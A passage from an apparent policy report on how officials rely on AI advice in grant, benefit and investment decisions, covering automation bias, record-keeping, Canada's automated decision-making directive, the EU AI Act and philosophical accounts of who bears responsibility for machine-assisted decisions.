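The higher rate of agreement could mean that the reasons helped screeners find weaknesses in applications, or that they gave screeners without a firm view something to write in the file. With a criterion such as originality, no answer key can show which explanation is right. Written reasons do not always increase reliance, since the rationale hardly mattered in the pension experiment. Investors could compare a recommended allocation with their own in numbers, whereas a screener judging whether an idea is original may depend more on someone else's argument.

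MIT Solve also built a tool for its staff that estimates each application's chance of advancing and sorts applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review", according to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* How much the staff can correct depends on whether anyone still reads the applications marked "Fail", because a strong application among them will not reach the later judges unless someone takes it out of that group.

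*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people who talked to a politically biased model shifted their allocation of public resources towards its bias, whatever their own party. Most were unaware of this shift, so, like the participants who became more cautious about loans, they could not have accurately described the software's influence.

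When officials use a machine to help answer factual questions, its accuracy seems to matter most. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food benefits in the United States, mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer such questions when its information was correct. Caseworkers therefore still have to notice when the chatbot is wrong.

Some kinds of machine error are harder to catch than others. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested four AI systems and found outdated or invented information, misunderstandings of finance, and errors carried over from one step to the next. An analyst can check an outdated profit figure against the company's latest report, but to catch a misunderstanding of finance, she has to understand the subject better than the model does.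 The paper concludes that the systems could beat the market with guidance and supervision, but it did not test how many errors ordinary reviewers would catch.

### Why the results differ

The participants in the loan experiment had almost no independent information. The applicant profiles contained the same seven facts that the model had used, so participants could disagree with how the model weighed them but could not discover that one was wrong. The hotline workers had the call and direct access to the county's records, so they could still find a family's history if the software had lost it. This is probably the most important difference between the two studies. NBIM analysts differ in the same way, since one can consult dozens of sources on an American bank while another has only a single regional newspaper.

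The effect of expertise is harder to assess. It did not make the MIT Solve experts noticeably more resistant to AI advice than volunteers, and it led the forecasters in Logg and colleagues' experiments to disregard good advice. In Allegheny County it seems to have helped, perhaps because the workers had learned to read the records before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later workers who have always had a score will be equally good at spotting errors. A county could not answer this from a study of its first two years with the software.

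The kind of question also matters. Researchers have mostly observed automation bias in diagnosis, such as in cockpits and hospitals, where there is a fact to find. They have mostly studied algorithm aversion in forecasting, where users often see even the best method fail. Checking whether an invoice matches a claim is like diagnosis, while predicting whether a jobseeker will find work by spring is forecasting. Agencies often give their staff the same sort of score for both.

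Time pressure and complex tasks can increase overreliance, according to earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Both are common where agencies introduce such tools. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* gives rising numbers of applications and limited capacity as the reasons for introducing its tool. Participants in the loan experiment also worked quickly, though by choice. They spent an average of 19 minutes on the whole task, instructions included, which is less than 40 seconds for each of 30 decisions.

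Overriding the software can also take effort or harm a worker's reputation. The hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to close some of the reports the software flagged, and they still closed about a third of those. Nobody knows how many more they would have closed without the rule. Earlier experiments found that people who expect to answer for their decisions show less automation bias. This effect could easily reverse if an agency asks for an explanation only when someone disagrees with the software, as Austria's employment service planned to do.

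Finally, the investors and most of Logg and colleagues' participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so they had something to compare it with. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. A person who sees the advice first may never form a separate opinion.

### Two offices with an agreement rate of 92%

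Suppose the officials in a grant office first judge 1,000 applications without software and then see the software's recommendation for each. Each application has one right answer, either to approve or to refuse. The recommendation differs from the officials' judgement on 200 applications, and they switch to it in 120 of them. Their final decisions match the recommendations in these 120 cases and in the 800 that already matched, so the agreement rate is 92%. The switch rate, the share of disagreements in which people drop their first judgement, is 60%.

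In the 200 disagreements, the software was right 110 times and the officials 90 times. The table compares two offices that each switched 120 times.

| | Office 1 | Office 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the software was right (110 cases) | 80 | 110 |
| Switched when the software was wrong (90 cases) | 40 | 10 |
| Correct final decisions in the 200 disagreements | 130 | 190 |
| Switch rate | 60% | 60% |
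| Agreement rate | 92% | 92% |

The first office makes 80 good switches and keeps its own correct answer in 50 cases, for a total of 130 correct decisions. The second makes 110 good switches and keeps 80 correct answers, for a total of 190. The officials would have been right 90 times if they had ignored the software and 110 times if they had always followed it. Both offices do better than either the officials or the software alone, but the second office's gain over the software is 80 decisions, four times the first office's 20.

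The possible range is even wider. If a of the 120 switches are good, 120 − a are bad, and the number of correct decisions is a + 90 − (120 − a) = 2a − 30. Since a can be anything from 30 to 110, an office with an agreement rate of 92% could get between 30 and 190 of the disputed cases right. The second office did as well as possible with 120 switches. An office that picked its 120 switches at random would get 102 right on average, so the first office is showing some judgement, though not much.

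The 800 cases without a disagreement raise the agreement rate but don't measure the software's influence, because the officials had reached the same answer alone. These cases can also contain mistakes. If the officials and the software are both biased against small rural theatres, for example, they will agree on refusing them, and counting switches will not reveal the bias.

The Polish override rate and SKAI's voting record are less informative still, because they come without any first judgement to compare them with.

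### What to record

The two offices become distinguishable only if someone keeps five pieces of information on each case.

| Record | What it makes it possible to find out |
|---|---|
| First judgement | Whether the advice could have changed anything |
| Advice | What the official actually saw |
| Final decision | Whether the official switched |
| Reason | Which evidence the official relied on |
| Later outcome | Whether switching or refusing to switch was right |

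Without a record of the first judgement, no one can identify the 120 switches among the 800 cases of agreement. The judgement has to be recorded before the advice appears, because people who have seen the advice may sincerely misremember what they originally thought.

An office also has to keep a record of faulty advice as it appeared on the screen. The Allegheny study depended on having both the score workers saw and the correct one. If the county had kept only the corrected scores, workers who had sensibly rejected a faulty low score would have appeared to be following a high one.

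The reason an official gives is useful because others can check it. A reviewer can follow "The court cleared the company, see paragraph nine" to a particular document, but "agrees with assessment" gives them nothing to look up. Officials need to give reasons when they follow the advice as well as when they reject it, because in all 40 of the first office's bad switches the official ended up agreeing with the advice. But a reason doesn't prove what caused a decision. Green and Chen's participants would have given honest reasons without mentioning that the score had made them more cautious.

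Asking officials for a first judgement means they have to read the whole file before they get any help, which uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. They may also defend an answer once they have written it down. An office could reduce these problems by asking for a first judgement in only one case in ten. But that would be 100 of the 1,000 applications, with only about 20 expected disagreements, too few to tell a careful official from a lucky one. The sample would be more useful for judging the office as a whole.

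Another method is to withhold the advice in randomly chosen cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains how to analyse such a trial and applies the analysis to one in which a judge saw risk assessments only for randomly selected defendants. Comparing the two sets of cases shows how much the advice changes decisions on average, without asking anyone for an answer before they see the advice. In that trial, the overall effect on the judge's decisions was small. The method cannot show whether the advice changed the judge's decision in a particular case, which is what the person affected would want to know.

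### The outcomes nobody sees

The fifth record is often impossible to obtain. A loan office can see whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The same gap exists in the data used to train the software. Green and Chen built their models from 47,141 defendants whom courts had released and 45,218 people who had received loans, because nobody could observe what detained defendants or refused applicants would have done.

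A loan office's records show how many approved applicants defaulted but not how many refused applicants would have, so the records alone can't show whether the office chose well. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of them default, a rate of 10%. If 40 of the 400 refused applicants would also have defaulted, they were as safe as those approved, and the office turned away 360 good borrowers without lowering its default rate. If 200 would have defaulted, the refused applicants were five times as risky, and the office chose well.

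An official who wanted to refuse but approved on the software's advice will eventually learn whether the advice was right, but one who wanted to approve and refused on its advice will not. The office therefore gets evidence about advice to refuse only when officials override it. If they always follow it, the software can be far too strict for years without any visible mistakes.

In Allegheny County, too, families could receive post-investigation services only if a worker had ordered an investigation. A second report about the same child may show that closing the first without an investigation was a mistake, but the data do not include harm that nobody reports.

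Investments differ in this respect. A fund that sells listed shares can still look up their price, as NBIM did with the steel producer, although the price is a poor test of whether a flag was right. A board that declines to build a power plant has no price to look up. If another investor builds it, the managers and loans will be different, so the plant's profits will not show what the first investor would have earned.

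Public bodies can partly make up for missing outcomes. A loan office can approve a small random sample of borderline applicants it would otherwise refuse, accepting some extra defaults to learn whether such applicants repay. A court could hardly release dangerous defendants for this purpose, nor could a hotline ignore reports of abuse. An office that assigns files to officials at random can also compare strict officials with lenient ones. The additional people approved by lenient officials show how some of those refused by strict officials would have fared.

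A reviewer can also check the facts behind a decision instead of waiting for its consequences. Anyone can compare the summary that led to a documentary's rejection with the application, even though nobody can know how the film would have turned out. In the furniture maker's case, the fund could have had someone read the article to the end on the day of the sale to find out whether the court had cleared the company.

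## Canada and the European Union: rules that assign duties in advance

Canada and the European Union both have rules that assign duties before a system handles any applications. Without such a rule, an office that bought software to save time has little reason to record how its officials use it. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making makes a senior official responsible for each system. The EU's AI Act, a regulation that applies in every member state, divides the duties between the organisation that builds a system and the one that uses it.

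### Which systems the Canadian directive covers

The directive took effect in 2019. Amendments of 24 June 2025 were meant partly to strengthen the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has a much wider scope than the European rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers software that makes an administrative decision or supports one at any stage, even if an officer makes the final decision. An administrative decision is one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Scores and recommendations count, as do summaries of a client's file that an officer uses to judge eligibility. Clients can be businesses as well as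 individuals. A pilot counts as soon as its output affects a real client, so a department could not avoid the directive by giving its software the label that the Kazakh railway prospectus gives SKAI.

The directive also covers simple rule-based programs if they replace or assist human judgement. It leaves out plain calculations and criteria that the law fully defines, such as a minimum age of 18. The directive would arguably have applied to Robodebt because income averaging replaced the enquiries that officers used to make, although the Australian department could have called the averaging a calculation.

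About 97 federal institutions have to follow the directive, but the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute. This is a large gap because the agency pays child benefits as well as collecting taxes, and because a tax administration ran the Dutch risk model.

### From 65 questions to four levels

A department first fills in the questionnaire described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of these points, and questions about the effects on people, businesses and the environment account for 52. The remaining risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

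Another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, cover how the department will control the risks, for example through audit trails and appeals. A department that earns at least 60 of these points (80%) may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

The table shows the main requirements at each level in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft of the 2025 amendments. The adopted version numbers some provisions differently, so its wording may also differ in places.

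| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Explanation | General, published | Also individual reasons for each refusal | As level II | As level II |
| Human role | Checks quality and can override | As level I | Makes the final decision | As level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

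An assistant deputy minister is a senior civil servant who typically runs a branch. The deputy head is the department's top civil servant, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. Before its 2025 amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* did not require anyone to approve a level I or II system.

### A grant programme from scoring to sign-off

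CanExport SMEs, a programme run by the foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, helps small companies sell abroad. It received 4,406 applications in 2024–25 and funded about 36% of them, according to the Trade Commissioner Service's *CanExport SMEs*. The service's *How applications are assessed* lists criteria that include whether a project's aims are realistic and whether the applicant has studied its target market. Suppose the ministry introduced a language model that read each application and recommended approval or refusal. The software and scores in this example are invented.

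The ministry's answers give the tool 92 of the 169 risk points, or 54%, which would put it at level III. But the ministry also earns 62 of the 75 points for controlling risks, in the second part of the questionnaire, so it deducts 15% from the risk score. That leaves 78.2 points, or 46%, and the tool falls to level II. If the ministry had earned 59 points for its controls, three fewer, the tool would have stayed at level III. Unlike level II, that level requires a person to make the final decision on each grant and the deputy minister to approve the tool.

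| Step | What happens | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The ministry consults its lawyers and completes the first assessment | Assistant deputy minister for the programme |
| Review | An outside expert examines the tool, and the ministry publishes the findings or a summary | The same assistant deputy minister |
| Before launch | The ministry repeats the assessment on the finished tool and publishes it | The same assistant deputy minister |
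| Sign-off | Somebody approves the tool for use | Assistant deputy minister at level II, deputy minister at level III |
| Each application | The tool recommends, or at level II may decide alone | The programme officer, if one decides; otherwise the assistant deputy minister |
| Refusal | The company receives the main reasons and its options for appeal | Assistant deputy minister, for making sure this happens |
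| After launch | The ministry tracks outcomes, complaints and overrides | The same assistant deputy minister |

The deputy head can give the assistant deputy minister's duties to another senior official, but either way the Government of Canada's questionnaire has a field for the assistant deputy minister's name near the top of its first section. If the tool wrongly turned down companies with little export history, a parliamentary committee would know which official to call to testify. She could not excuse herself by saying that the supplier had built the tool, because testing and monitoring it would be her job. The directive also reserves the government's right to test software it licenses and to let outsiders audit it.

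The Government of Canada's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* recommends that each department's chief data officer lead AI governance while its chief information officer manages IT. Both officials might share the blame, but the duties in the table still belong to the assistant deputy minister.

### What is known about compliance

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) aimed to increase and verify compliance with the directive. That suggests the secretariat, which oversees the directive, could not yet be sure that departments were following it. The draft amendments would have the assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how a system meets the requirements and send it to the secretariat before the system launches.

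Departments do publish assessments on the Open Government Portal, including entries for Veterans Affairs Canada's mental health and disability benefits. The directive requires an assessment to appear before the software handles its first real case, but the release dates do not show whether it did. The government also keeps a public register of its AI systems, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026). To count the systems that lack an assessment, a reader would have to match the register against the portal and then work out which registered systems affect administrative decisions. Comparing levels over time is even harder because, as the World Privacy Forum (2024) reports, the secretariat has changed the scoring.

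Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the amended directive, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* in The Button Newsletter, which comes from a digital services firm. The deadline alone does not show that departments complied.

The sanctions for breaching these duties are also weak. Mabkhout, in a French-language legal analysis that uses this directive as its example, argues that government directives are not truly legally binding. The older text had a section on the consequences of ignoring the directive, which could include any measure allowed by Canada's financial administration law. The 2024 draft deleted that section, though the Treasury Board's general compliance framework, which the section referred to, is a separate document.

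### Provider and deployer in the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed and puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. If a benefits office licenses scoring software, the supplier is the provider and the office is the deployer. The heaviest duties apply only to systems the act classes as high-risk.

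Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time, although "support" could be read to include it. Lack of time was the main practical problem for the Austrian counsellors. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that it is using such a system to make or assist decisions about them.

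Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must identify the groups affected, the likely harms, the arrangements for human oversight and what the body will do if the harms occur. The body must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market for AI systems.

Article 86 closes part of the gap that appeared in the Austrian case, where a jobseeker's right to an explanation depended on whether the decision counted as automated. People can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision if it seriously affects them and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer need only have based its decision on the system's output, so clients of both the careful Ms Huber and the careless Mr Berger could ask.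 The article applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right.

A public body can easily become a provider. The Austrian employment service had its jobseeker score developed for its own use, so it would have been both provider and deployer. An office would also become a provider if an official used a general chatbot to decide who is eligible for a welfare payment, much as DOGE used ChatGPT on humanities grants, because the chatbot would then serve a high-risk purpose. The office would take on provider's duties that it could hardly fulfil with only a prompt and a spreadsheet.

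The act is less specific about individuals' duties than Canada's directive. It requires the agency to choose competent overseers but does not identify which senior official is accountable for the system. It also lets each member state decide to what extent authorities can fine public bodies.

### High-risk decisions and the later dates

Annex III of the act lists the high-risk uses. The most important entry for allocation decisions covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Dutch childcare model would very probably fall under this entry, as would the Austrian score, which influenced what help unemployed people received. Other entries cover admission to education, recruitment and the credit ratings of individuals.

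A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it only performs a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, so calling the Austrian score a "second opinion" would not have exempted it.

The list leaves out many allocation decisions. Grants to companies are not covered, because the entry on benefits concerns natural persons. A CanExport applicant in Canada therefore has protections that a similar company in the EU lacks. A scholar's research fellowship is probably not covered either, since it is hard to describe as essential assistance. The act also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not have applied to Robodebt.

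These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The act as adopted in 2024 gave systems already in use by public authorities until August 2030 to comply. Until the duties apply, people in the EU must rely mainly on data protection law and ordinary rights of appeal.

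### Named officials in Australia and the United States

Australia has no general law of this kind, although the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended one in 2023. The government consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). For now, individual statutes assign responsibility. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025) advises officials preparing legislation that it must specify who may authorise an automated system, and that this will inevitably be someone senior, such as the minister or the head of the department. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill for a mandatory framework with human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government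 was unlikely to support the bill because it was preparing its own safeguards, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article on Chaney's website.

In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, within days of the letters that ended the humanities grants. It requires federal agencies to appoint a chief AI officer. It treats AI as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Such uses require testing, an impact assessment and human oversight. The chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing, so there is a record of who granted the waiver. But the officer can answer only for uses that somebody reports, and at the humanities agency even the acting chair did not know that ChatGPT had been used.

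### The objection that it is all paperwork

Critics can object that the department that wants the software also completes the Canadian questionnaire that scores it. The instructions also tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for a question about safeguards, but for a question about risk it makes an unknown risk count as a low one. A department that did not know what data its supplier had used could end up with a lower level than one that had found out.

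Some answers also read as if nobody expected a challenge. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a model that helps to prioritise recalculations of unemployment insurance. When asked how it would confine the system to clients' needs, the department began by stressing strict adherence to the Treasury Board secretariat's guidelines. That promise adds little, since the rules already require the department to complete the form. The human decision required at levels III and IV can also become a formality, since Mr Berger's signature would be enough to satisfy the rule.

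Even a weak assessment form can be useful to people outside the department. Kaye (2025) describes an immigration lawyer who criticises the Canadian assessments but still relies on them as his main public source about the government's systems. The American scholars had to sue and wait for months before they learned that a chatbot had sorted their grants. An assessment published beforehand would have given them the tool's purpose and the name of an official to question, even if every score in it had been too generous.

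This makes the duties more convincing as a source of evidence than as a safety check. The quality of that evidence depends on what the rules require an office to record. The 2024 draft for Canada requires departments to document overrides and use them to correct problems. In the two invented grant offices, however, a log of overrides would contain none of the bad switches. Neither the draft nor the AI Act requires officials to record their first judgement.

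### The gap for state investors

The Canadian directive does not cover state funds. It applies to departments listed in three schedules of the Financial Administration Act, which include neither Crown corporations (companies the state owns) nor CPP Investments, the pension investor that has tried out AI agents. The older text allowed Crown corporations to adopt the requirements by agreement with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, while the 2024 draft only encourages bodies outside the directive to follow them as good practice. Even a fund inside a department would probably not be covered, because a decision to buy or sell shares does not ordinarily determine a client's rights, privileges or interests.

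The AI Act contains no general exemption for state funds, but Annex III does not list investment decisions. Software that a fund in the EU used to rank job applicants would be high-risk, but the same software would not be if the fund used it to decide which investments to sell. Someone the fund turned down for a job could ask for an explanation, while the mining company that lost an investor over a mistaken name could not. A program with a vote on the fund's board would also not be high-risk unless it took part in decisions that Annex III lists, such as hiring.

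Older rules still apply, including the fiduciary duty that directors usually owe the fund to act loyally and with reasonable care. The statute governing CPP Investments, for example, holds directors and officers to the standard of a reasonably prudent person and requires a special examination of the organisation at least once every six years.

These rules establish who is accountable for the fund, but they were not written to find faults in software. In the mining case, the board might have failed in its duty of care if it had never asked how often the program confused company names. If it had approved sensible tests that missed this error, it would probably have met the duty, and the public would bear the loss.

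A fund could adopt the Canadian questionnaire voluntarily, since the government publishes it under an open licence, but the resulting level might be misleading. Much of the score depends on personal data and harm to individuals, and a program that screens listed companies involves little of either. Even if it moved billions, it could easily come out at level I or II, where no human has to make the final decision. The parts worth copying are those that do not depend on the score, above all the requirement that a named senior official be responsible for the system and publish an assessment before anyone uses it.

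## Who should answer when the shares cannot be separated

A state fund that copied the Canadian rule would have a named official to question about its software. It would still have to decide whether she deserves blame for a bad result, and whether the analyst who accepted the recommendation shares that blame. There are five competing proposals for who or what should answer: the official who signs, the institution, each contributor in proportion, the people who designed and approved the system, or the system itself. Each proposal responds to a difficulty that philosophers described before public bodies began to use language models.

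### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone together, distorts the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official's conduct helped cause the result and whether she acted knowingly and freely.

Thompson (2017) later explained in *Designing Responsibility* that these questions can reach further than officials like to admit. If an official could excuse herself by saying that somebody else would have approved the decision anyway, so could each colleague who replaced her, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is also a limited excuse. A manager can be responsible for a mistake she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. If she gives analysts four minutes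 for each flag, she cannot plead that she did not know which flag they would misread.

Even so, Thompson concedes that an organisation can do more harm than its members are individually to blame for. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that claims that such a shortfall exists in principle are too hasty and mostly result from the method of analysis.

Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator answers for what a machine does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the computer scientist and philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that if a machine learns, neither of them may be able to predict its behaviour, even in principle, and that neither can then be responsible for it. Society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

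Unlike the problem of many hands, Matthias's gap can arise with a single careful operator. Robodebt had no such gap, because its arithmetic was easy to predict. A language model that invents a detail in a company summary comes closer to creating one. Nobody can predict which detail it will invent, but the people who deploy it know that language models do this. By Thompson's standard for ignorance, that knowledge is enough to keep them responsible for deploying it without a check.

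Sometimes nobody will deserve blame. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses an invented personnel manager, Herbert, who rejects an applicant, April, on a program's recommendation. The program is biased against Black women, but its recommendations come without reasons, and Herbert justifiably trusts it because it is accredited. Kozlovski draws on earlier work by Baum and colleagues to argue that Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination, because he could not have known about it. Herbert also cannot explain the recommendation and only passes it on.

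April's case can still go before a forum. A tribunal could summon the company, ask why it bought software that gives no reasons and order it to reconsider her application. This would be accountability in Bovens's sense, even if the tribunal blamed nobody. Philosophers often use "accountability" to mean deserving blame, which makes a gap in blame sound like a gap in every kind of accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) therefore treat the responsibility gap as several problems. Kozlovski lists gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is roughly people's sense of a duty to prevent harm.

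So someone can still be held accountable when blame cannot be assigned. But if the company can only tell the tribunal that the program was accredited, April will learn almost nothing. The tribunal needs somebody who can obtain the missing explanation, and the five proposals differ on who that should be.

### The official who signs

American aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives her the final say over its operation. Courts have applied this rule consistently, however much of the flight the autopilot controls. A similar rule for public bodies would give a rejected applicant one official to hold responsible, without anyone having to establish how much the software had contributed. It would also give officials a reason to read the file, since people who expected to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias in experiments.

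However, the person who signs may have had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the technology, at the expense of its nearest human operator.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so it disconnected and the crew had to fly the plane. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, where they mainly monitored the systems. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a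 pilot began to correct the angle, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, as if he had made things worse.

The French investigators described a combination of causes, including the warnings and the crew's training. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft.

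Elish does not claim that operators never make mistakes or that they always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Its screen indicated that no dose had been delivered, so the technician could not have noticed the fault, and the manufacturer got the blame. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when they could see that something was wrong, or could have checked. An analyst who approves a summary without opening the article behind it is in this position.

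Managers can take advantage of that. After a false match by facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and noted that two officers had been disciplined. He had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that the chief and the suppliers bore more responsibility than the officers because they had chosen to use the software. Green, who also ran the loan experiment with Chen, thinks that requiring human review generally moves accountability from agency leaders and suppliers to relatively powerless staff.

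*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a way to save part of the rule. The two philosophers agree that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person who presses a button whenever a light goes on controls very little. But they hold that a pilot must check before take-off, or have somebody check for him, whether the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do.

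An official could have the same duty before she signs her first recommendation. She should find out whether she can see the sources, has time to read them and may refuse. If she cannot do these things but signs anyway, she is partly responsible for later mistakes because of that choice, as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. If she objects and her manager orders her to continue, much of that responsibility passes to the manager. She would still have to explain what she did, but her signature would not make her answerable for everything.

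### The institution

If the institution answers for whatever its staff or software contributed, a person with a wrongful debt does not have to find out which of them caused it. The Australian settlement largely worked this way. An institution can also pay far more than an official could, and it can change the procedure for future applicants. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can be a moral agent, but Thompson points out that a state can fine an organisation or condemn its behaviour without settling that question.

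However, making only the institution answer has drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* asks how holding a whole group responsible for harm caused by a few members can be fair to the rest. Thompson has the opposite worry, that if the organisation takes all the blame, the people who made the worst mistakes are treated the same as everyone else and may escape blame altogether.

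Thompson's example is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its 567-page report deliberately assigned no individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson finds this understandable, but argues that a report is a poorer guide for future officials if it leaves out who made the wrong decisions. Taxpayers also end up paying when a public body is fined, as in the Dutch case.

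A defender of institutional responsibility can reply that the institution should compensate people first and investigate its staff afterwards, so that those harmed do not have to wait. But once it has paid, the institution has little reason to examine its own managers unless an auditor, a court or a parliament can force it to.

State funds also raise the question of which institution should answer. *Attribution and Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Peterson, 2026) examines when international law treats a fund's conduct as the conduct of the state. As one example, it cites a Human Rights Watch report that Saudi agents flew to Istanbul, where the journalist Jamal Khashoggi was murdered, on two planes owned by a company that the Saudi fund controlled. There are now more than 100 sovereign wealth funds, and their varied structures can blur the line between public and private bodies. If a fund is a separate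 company, a minister may tell parliament to ask the fund, while the fund tells foreign claimants that it is not the state. This uncertainty exists even without a program that proposes investments, but if the fund uses one, the minister and the fund can both blame the program too.

### Division by contribution

Some people contribute more than others, and it seems fair for their responsibility to reflect this. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to measure it:

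degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

In a vote, a winning candidate's supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make that supporter's vote decisive. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to switch before any one supporter could change the result, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive and their degree is 1. Anyone who voted for the loser has a degree of 0.

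Suppose a board has eight members and needs five votes to approve an investment. After an 8–0 vote, three others would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each member has a degree of responsibility of 1/4. After a 5–3 vote, each supporter has a degree of 1. This measure matches the common intuition that a person bears more responsibility when the result depended on her. It also avoids the conclusion that nobody caused a unanimous decision just because no single vote was decisive.

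The degrees add up to 2 after the 8–0 vote and to 5 after the 5–3 vote. Shares of a bill must add up to 1, so the degrees cannot be used as shares directly. A court could divide each degree by the total, but every supporter would then owe the same amount, which the court could work out without the formula.

If the measure counts only votes, it also misses much of the influence of an AI member such as SKAI. Suppose the AI member sends the seven human directors an analysis in favour of the investment, and the board then votes 8–0 for it. The AI member's vote has a degree of 1/4, like everyone else's. But if the analysis had been against the investment, the AI member would have voted no, and some of the directors might have followed it. The table treats the analysis as a separate cause.

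| Human directors who would have followed negative advice | Votes for the investment in that case | Degree of responsibility of the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 6 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1/2 |
| 3 or more | 4 or fewer | 1 |

The formula therefore works only if somebody knows which row applies, and the minutes would record an 8–0 vote in all four rows. The directors could say what they would have done, but participants in the loan experiment did not notice how a score had changed their decisions, so the directors might answer sincerely and still be wrong.

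The result also depends on which causes the investigator includes. Chockler and Halpern imagine two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it. Her throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in a model that includes only the throws and the broken bottle, but it can have a degree of 1 in a model that also records whose stone hit the bottle. So a software supplier and an analyst could each hire an expert who used the formula correctly and reached the result that suited the client.

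Chockler and Halpern define degree of blame as a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations that person considered possible before acting, weighted by their probability. Suppose a director votes by absentee ballot and thinks there is an 80% chance that the result will be 8–0 and a 20% chance that it will be 5–3 with her in the majority. Her degree of blame for the approval is 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. If she also thinks the investment has a 10% chance of losing money, whatever the vote, her degree of blame for a loss is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

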